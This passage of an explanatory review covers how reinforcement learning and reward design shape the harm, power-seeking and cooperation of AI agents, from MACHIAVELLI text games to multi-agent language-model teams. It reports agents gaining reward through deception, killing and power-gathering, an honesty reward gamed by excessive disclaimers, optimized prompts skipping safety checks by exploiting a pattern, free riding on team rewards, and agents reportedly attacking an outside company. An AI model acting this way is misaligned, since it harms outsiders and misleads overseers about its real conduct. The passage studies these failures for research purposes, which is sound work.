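| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained on points with the penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
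| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 98 | 101 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 101 | 99 |

Training on points alone more than doubled the score but raised violations by 62%. The penalty removed most of that increase and lowered the agent's score by 2 points, or about 7%. Much of the harm in these games therefore brought the agent little benefit. But the protection was uneven. Deception fell to 98, while unfair treatment remained at 121 and non-physical harm at 124.

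The language model was Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023 and scored barely higher than random play, so its results are weak evidence about newer models.

Each of these agents trained and played in a single game, so their results don't show whether restraint carries over to new tasks. Mujtaba and colleagues' harm classifiers did carry over to new games. They were trained on other games in the benchmark and identified harmful actions in the test games with an average accuracy of about 89%.

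They then used these classifiers to steer a trained agent without retraining it. At each step, the agent's choice depended partly on its own preferences and partly on a classifier's prediction for one type of harm. With equal weight on both, violations fell to 100, but the score fell to 15.6, a much larger drop than the penalty caused. With all the weight on the classifier, steering away from killing reduced killing to 50, but the agents scored no higher than random play.

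Steering agents away from one type of harm can increase another. In these games, the alternative to killing someone is often to deceive them, so agents that killed less tended to deceive more.

Mujtaba and colleagues also used the classifiers in reverse, to steer the agents that had the artificial conscience toward harm. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the agent trained on points alone. Whoever controls an agent after training may therefore be able to undo its restraint.

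### Newer models in older adventures

In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), language models with no special training for the task play 25 text adventures from the 1980s for up to 500 steps each. Its harm score uses a different labeling scheme from MACHIAVELLI's, so the two scores are not comparable. These are the results for four models with access to the games' official hints.

| Model | Progress through the games | Harm |
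|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |

Grok 4 did almost twice as much harm as o3 while making about the same progress, so the extra harm was not necessary for playing well. The comparison shows that models with similar skill can differ greatly in restraint, but not which part of their training caused the difference. Newer models have since replaced all four.

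### Moral training with larger models

Recent studies have tested whether moral training changes how models behave in stories and written dilemmas. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a dataset of 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and a method that rewards a model for both its decision and its reasoning. On unfamiliar scenarios, scores for agreement with the chosen principle rose by 0.757 with utilitarian training and 0.450 with deontological training. This is good evidence that a model can learn to apply a principle to new cases of the same kind, but a model doesn't have to give anything up to choose the right answer in a written dilemma.

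*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) is closer to the original question. Singh trained three larger models on the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, rewarding them with either their own points alone or their own points plus a moral reward for each action. He then gave them 30 short stories about topics such as bribery and scarce medicine, each with four choices. The score averages labels for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so lower is better.

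| Model | No training | Trained on own points | Trained with the moral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

Compared with no training, the moral reward improved the scores of two models and worsened the third's. The benefit for Llama is less convincing because selfish training lowered its score almost as much (middle column). In all three models, the moral reward gave slightly better scores than selfish training, but differences of about 0.01 on 30 stories could easily be due to chance. Singh also acknowledges that the labels reflect one research group's judgment.

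On 200 yes-or-no questions from an established test of moral judgment, the largest model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after training with the moral reward. Accuracy was 77.5% after selfish training, so playing the game did not cause the drop. The moral reward did slightly improve this model's choices in the stories. Singh also found that the model held up much better against prompts designed to make it behave unethically, which is hard to explain as a habit of choosing one option.

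Other work gives reason to doubt that good behavior in a test reflects a stable concern for others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites findings that models often give a different verdict when asked about the same dilemma again, and that superficial rewording can also change the verdict. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with a moral context, and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

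A reward for a virtue can also teach a model to show the signs of that virtue without having it. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run partly because agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

Identical behavior can come from different objectives. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, one trained on purely self-interested example decisions and the other on decisions that also reflected a moral term. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, both versions proposed equal splits. A self-interested player has a reason to be fair when the other player can refuse, so the game could not distinguish the two versions.

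### Gathering resources on others' behalf

Even if training produces an agent that acts for the benefit of others, it might learn to gather money, tools or influence, because these are useful for helping others as well as itself. And unless its training environment is purely cooperative, it will sometimes earn reward by getting them before someone else does.

For example, suppose taking a tool would raise A's return by 3 and B's by 2 but lower C's by 6. If A's reward counts only its own return, A gets 3 for taking the tool. If it also counts B's return, A gets 5, which gives it a stronger reason to take the tool. If it counts C's return as well, A gets −1 and does not take it.

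Including everyone removes the incentive in this case. But if taking tools helped everyone in most training games, A might still learn to take them whenever it could, just as Gemma learned to choose the first action.

The experimental evidence is only indirect. In MACHIAVELLI, the agent trained on points gained 64% more power than random play. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents, those that sought less power also tended to kill and steal less. This supports the link between gathering power and harming others, but the agent was rewarded for its own score, not anyone else's. In Craft-World, described earlier, a learner rewarded for another agent's prospects gathered extra wood and a spare hammer, but left them for that agent to use.

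On the other hand, the artificial conscience reduced power almost to the random level with little downside. This suggests that a designer can discourage power-gathering by penalizing it directly, but it does not show that counting others' rewards is enough to discourage it. The matrix games provide no evidence either way, because players cannot gather power in them.

More varied training could plausibly fix both problems. A designer could shuffle the names and positions of the actions, change the payoffs so that cooperation sometimes means choosing the second action, and include games in which gathering resources hurts the people the agent is supposed to help. No single habit would then earn a high reward in every game. Researchers trained Overcooked agents in many kitchens for the same reason. The test games would also have to include cases like Defective Coordination, where an agent can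 treat others well only if it stops doing what worked before.

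## Teams of language-model agents trained on one shared reward

Moral rewards train one model to treat a partner well. Researchers and companies also train teams of language models to write software or search the web together, usually with a main reward based on the team's finished work. Individual rewards made language models greedy in Trust-and-Split. A shared reward removes the conflict between teammates' rewards, as it did in Overcooked, but it doesn't show which agent earned it or account for effects on anyone outside the team.

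### Two models writing one program

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of small language models with a method called MAGRPO. In the coding task, one model writes a helper function while the other writes the main function of the same program. They work at the same time and can't see each other's code. Both then receive the same reward, which has four levels:

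1. The program contains a correctly defined helper function and main function.
2. The code follows Python's syntax.
3. The program passes its tests, with partial credit for passing some of them.
4. The main function makes proper use of the helper function.

A level adds to the reward only if the program has met the requirements of all the levels before it.

For each problem, the two models write a group of G joint answers. The advantage of joint answer g is its return minus the group's average:

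A(g) = R(g) − (1/G) · Σ R

Piche and colleagues also compared games within a group, but they calculated a separate advantage for each player. In MAGRPO, both models get the same advantage, so training encourages or discourages both parts of an answer together.

The table shows what this means for a group of four answers. Suppose each level is worth 1 point.

| Helper function | Main function | Reward | Advantage for both models |
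|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Solves the whole problem alone | 3 | +0.5 |
| Useful | Uses the helper and passes every test | 4 | +1.5 |
| Useful | Contains a syntax error | 1 | −1.5 |
| Useful | Fails every test | 2 | −0.5 |

The best answer correctly gets the largest advantage. But training also encourages the useless helper function in the first row and discourages the useful one in the third, because the helper's advantage depends on what the other model did. These errors tend to average out over many groups. The fourth level addresses them more directly, because the pair earns that point only if the helper function is used.

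Liu and colleagues compared pairs of 3-billion-parameter models with a single 7-billion-parameter model. They used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that two programmers can sensibly divide. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
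| Untrained pair working at the same time | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| MAGRPO, one attempt | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, with error reports and another attempt | 68.4 | 75.0 |

In the untrained pairs, the main model often wrote code that didn't match what the helper function did. Training mostly fixed this, and the score for using the helper rose from about 23% to 83%. But with one attempt, the trained pair beat the single model only on problems suited to splitting into two functions. Some HumanEval problems are as simple as finding the length of a string, and in those the main function could do little more than call the helper. The last row isn't a fair comparison with the single models, which received no error reports.

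The pairs found several ways to divide the work. Sometimes the helper function did the main calculation and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. In other cases the main model split the problem and left part of it to the helper, which was more efficient but led to more errors.

Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. The trained pair earned 94.5% of the possible return, compared with 36.7% for a single 4-billion-parameter model, and took a third of the time. This is weak evidence of the summaries' quality, because the reward measured only their lengths, how many words they shared and how many transition words they used, and none of these measures compares a summary with the post. Liu and colleagues call them simple approximations of what a better reward model would measure.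 A pair could earn the full reward for two well-matched summaries of something the post never said, and the reward would not account for any harm to a reader who believed them.

### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trains much larger teams. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm" in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task and creates subagents to work on the parts at the same time. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches, for one task.

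Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as information from the environment. Moonshot chose this design because training all the agents together was likely to be unstable and because the final result doesn't show which agents did well. The team can answer correctly despite one subagent's mistake, or incorrectly even though most subagents did their work properly. Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning to leave the work to others, but it also prevents them from learning to work together better.

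The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

| Term | What it rewards | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| r_perf | The quality of the final result | |
| r_parallel | Creating subagents | Serial collapse: the orchestrator does all the work itself |
| r_finish | Subagents completing their subtasks | Spurious parallelism: the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in a useful way |

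An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate may do better by working alone, and if it stops delegating, it never learns. The parallel term rewards it for continuing to delegate. On its own, that term would also reward the orchestrator for creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added the finish term. An orchestrator could presumably exploit this term too, by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

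Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, measured in what it calls critical steps. In each stage of a task, only the slowest subagent counts:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a search takes 60 steps of work, and creating subagents takes the orchestrator 1 step.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone | 60 | 60 |
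| Three subagents take 10, 20 and 30 steps | 61 | 31 |
| Three subagents take 20 steps each | 61 | 21 |
| The same three, plus three more that repeat their work | 121 | 21 |

The measure encourages an even division of work, but it neither rewards nor penalizes creating the three extra subagents. Moonshot separately rewarded using fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which may discourage some of this waste. The training prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but they required searches and large downloads that one agent could hardly finish within its limits.

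During training, accuracy and the number of subagents working at once rose steadily. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, the swarm scored 78.4 and a single agent scored 60.6. The single agent scored 74.9 when it could clear its working memory each time it filled up, so most of the apparent gain on this test did not require a team. Moonshot reported these results itself, and a swarm can use far more computation than one agent.

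Later tests support the decision not to reward parallel work for its own sake. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator tested, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

It is harder to tell how much each reward term contributed. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how researchers train such teams, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. But Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail about its data, its optimizer and the effect of removing each reward term for others to reproduce the training.

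### Who earned the reward

An agent may free ride on a shared reward for two reasons. It may have trouble learning that its own work affects the reward, which is the credit assignment problem seen in Cleanup. Or it may have learned this but have to put in all the effort for that work and receive only part of the benefit.

A difference reward addresses the first problem by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without the agent:

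difference reward for agent i = R − R₋ᵢ

Here R is the team's score and R₋ᵢ is its score without agent i. Suppose A and B write a report with a third teammate, D. A finds the sources, B writes the text, and D is supposed to check the facts but does nothing.

| Agent | Shared reward | Team's score without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 |

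If D checked the facts, the team's score would rise to 12. D's shared reward would rise by 2, and so would its difference reward, because the score without D would still be 10. The difference reward therefore leaves D's best choice the same, but it makes the effect of D's work easier to detect.

Suppose the team writes two reports. A and B do well on the first and badly on the second, and D works only on the second.

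| | Team's score | Score without D | D's advantage, shared reward | D's advantage, difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D does nothing | 10 | 10 | +2 | −1 |
| D checks the facts | 6 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

Each advantage is a run's reward minus the average reward of the two runs. The shared reward encourages D to do nothing, because D happened to be idle when its teammates did well, while the difference reward encourages it to work.

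More runs would also correct the error, but slowly. If A and B do well half the time, the score without D is 10 or 4, with a standard deviation of 3. After 18 runs in which D works and 18 in which it doesn't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1, half the size of D's real effect. If the rest of the team consisted of ten such pairs, each succeeding or failing independently, the same precision would take ten times as many runs. In a swarm of 100 agents, the shared reward would give very little information about any one of them.

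Difference rewards are hard to use in practice because they require finding out what would have happened without each agent. For a team of 100, rerunning the task with each agent missing in turn takes 100 extra runs. The designer must also decide what "without" means, since B might look for sources itself if A were gone. The same difficulty arises in choosing an inaction baseline for harm.

Duplicated work is another problem for difference rewards. If A and B both find an error worth 6 points, each gets a difference reward of zero, because the other would have found it anyway. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. A and B would each get 3, because each is the first to find the error in half of the orders. Calculating the Shapley value requires evaluating even more combinations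 of agents than difference rewards do, so researchers usually estimate it.

Zhang lists language-model methods that use each of these ideas. SHARP gives agents credit based on Shapley values. C3 estimates how the result would have differed without a particular message, and it was the only method in Zhang's collection that did this. Such estimates can matter a great deal in long tasks, where one warning that a plan won't work may decide the outcome while hundreds of other messages make no difference.

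### When helping costs the helper

The second cause of free riding arises only when an agent must give up some reward of its own to do the team's work. Suppose D gives up 1 point on another task to check the facts, and the three agents split the team's score equally. Checking adds 2 points to the team's score, but D receives only two thirds of a point, so it does better by not checking. With the full shared reward or a difference reward, D would receive all 2 points and would check the facts. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after work by Bengt Holmström.

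Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around this problem. In the basic version, two agents each have a case with several options. The value of each option is visible, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The game has three decisions:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn the other's unsafe option.
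2. An agent that paid can post a warning on a public board.
3. Each agent chooses an option for its own case. It earns 0.15 for choosing the best safe option, and both agents earn another 0.50 if both do so.

The amount of reward an agent loses by making the query determines whether the game is a social dilemma. In the table, an agent that receives no warning chooses the unsafe option because that option looks the most valuable in the basic version of the game.

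| Query cost | Both query | Only the partner queries: agent, partner | Neither queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 each | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35 each |
| 0.20 | 0.45 each | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.35 each |
| 0.40 | 0.25 each | 0.50, −0.40 | 0.35 each |

If the penalty for querying is 0.10, an agent does best to query when its partner does. At 0.20, it does better by using its partner's warning and giving none, although both would be better off if both queried. This dilemma exists whenever the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, querying isn't worthwhile even for the pair as a whole.

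Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four others at the standard cost of 0.10, with each model playing both roles. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every game, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22%, and Claude Fable 5 in none. The best open-weight model succeeded in 27%, and eight of the 14 never did. Free riding explains only some of these failures. Some models queried often but seldom passed on what they had learned, and others gave answers in the wrong format.

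When Malenfant raised the cost of querying, Sol kept querying at costs where a selfish agent would have stopped. It queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. An agent maximizing the team's score would do roughly the same.

A second experiment separated private incentives from the team's. The partner followed a script, and Malenfant varied the share α of the team's benefit that went to the tested agent. With the numbers used here, querying gains the agent α and costs it 0.35 + k, where k is the query cost. A selfish agent should therefore query only when

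α > 0.35 + k

Sol, Opus and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched very close to this threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never queried when its share was just below the threshold and always did when it was just above. A model that cooperated when helping raised its score could therefore stop as soon as helping no longer did.

Some models departed from the selfish rule. Fable queried in 98% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. But Fable had queried in only 27% of the standard games, so an agent that sacrifices its own payoff to help in one test may not do so in another.

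### A better score with fewer warnings

Malenfant also tried to improve the teams through imitation training. This raised the success rate of SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, from 1% to 65%, because the model learned to query and pass on warnings. Qwen3-0.6B learned to query but not to use the answers, and its success rate stayed below 1%.

Another method, GEPA, rewrote each model's prompt to raise the team's score. It raised Muse's success rate from 22% to 100%, while Muse's query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. The optimized prompts relied on this pattern, so the agents could skip the query and choose the second-highest option.

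This strategy is sensible as long as the pattern holds. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the visible values, the same prompts' success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% of games after the first change and 100% after the second. For Opus, one optimized prompt relied on queries and kept working after the change, while two relied on the pattern and failed. All three had scored 100% before the change, so the team's score gave no sign of the difference between them.

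Malenfant's answer, CREDIT, uses a comparison much like a difference reward. It replays a game with and without an agent's query:

value of the query = score with the query − best score without it

CREDIT makes this comparison in several games that look identical but have different unsafe options. An agent gets credit only if it queries in every game and each query improves the score, so a rule based on visible values can't earn credit. Malenfant reports that agents with prompts optimized this way kept relying on queries after the pattern changed. Muse and Opus then completed the whole process almost perfectly, but the open-weight models still had trouble using the warnings.

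The game is small, and changing a prompt differs from updating a model's weights. Still, if a designer rewards a team for avoiding harm in a few predictable situations, the agents could likewise learn which situations are safe and stop checking.

### Rewards in the published research

In Malenfant's game, everyone who needs a warning belongs to the team. Zhang's survey, which sorts published team rewards into eight families, helps show whether those rewards cover anyone else.

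| Family | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Shared | The team's final result |
| Individual | An agent's own result |
| Role-specific | How well an agent performs its role |
| Process | The quality of each step |
| Tool use | Successful use of tools |
| Debate or verifier | A judge's opinion of a message, or the outcome of a debate |
| Orchestration | Speed and completed subtasks |
| Hybrid | A weighted combination of the others |

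None of the eight is defined by effects on people or agents outside the team. The rewards that Liu and colleagues and Moonshot describe for their teams don't include a term for these effects either. For general tasks, Moonshot also uses models that assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and following instructions. These qualities represent the user's interests but not those of anyone else affected.

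Zhang's survey suggests that harm to outsiders has not become a standard part of team rewards, but it doesn't prove that no published reward includes it. Its collection of 84 works is selective and ends in early May 2026, and only 51 of them deal directly with language-model teams. The survey also groups rewards by where they come from, so a judge could penalize harm to outsiders without the method being listed in a separate category. One work in the collection, MAGIC, trains an attacker and a defender for safety, which might protect outsiders indirectly.

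Leaving outsiders out of the shared reward matters because groups of agents have already harmed outsiders. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that cooperating OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company in July. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested agents that were prompted rather than trained, in a simulated workspace, and found that a penalty for harming an absent team reduced the share of granted favors that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks in which agents granted a favor fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Neither case shows whether training on a shared reward makes such harm more likely. Testing that would require comparing teams trained with and without a reward term for outsiders.

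### Adding an outsider to the team's reward

A designer could make any of these rewards account for C by subtracting C's loss, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of one half, A and B would earn 7 for the original shortcut and 8 for the long way.

Group-relative training may still fail to teach A and B to take the long way. Suppose they try the task four times and take the long way once. The average reward is 7.25, so the long way gets an advantage of +0.75 and each shortcut gets −0.25. But if they take the shortcut all four times, every reward is 7 and every advantage is zero, so the team learns nothing from the penalty for harming C. MAGRPO and Kimi K2.5's training both subtract a group average in this way, so a penalty teaches a team to avoid harm only if some of its attempts do less harm than others.

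Moonshot had a similar problem with an orchestrator that never delegated, and its solution could work here. The designer could temporarily reward A and B for trying other routes, then remove that reward once they found the long way. The penalty for C's loss would have to stay, because without it training would lead them back to the shortcut.

A team's reward could also have levels, like MAGRPO's. In MAGRPO, a program with a syntax error earns nothing for its tests. Similarly, a team could earn nothing for its result if C lost more than a set amount. This would replace the penalty with a limit, as in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but C's loss would be much harder to check than a program's syntax.

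Difference rewards could help identify which agent should change its behavior. They don't protect C if the team's score leaves C out, because they only assign credit for that score. If the score includes C's loss, they penalize an agent that alone caused the loss for all of it, and they don't penalize teammates who had no part in it. But if A and B both act and either alone would have ruined C's work, they penalize neither, as with the inaction baseline. The designer would then need to use Shapley values, which would penalize each of them for half of C's loss, or compare the outcome with what would have happened if the whole team were absent.
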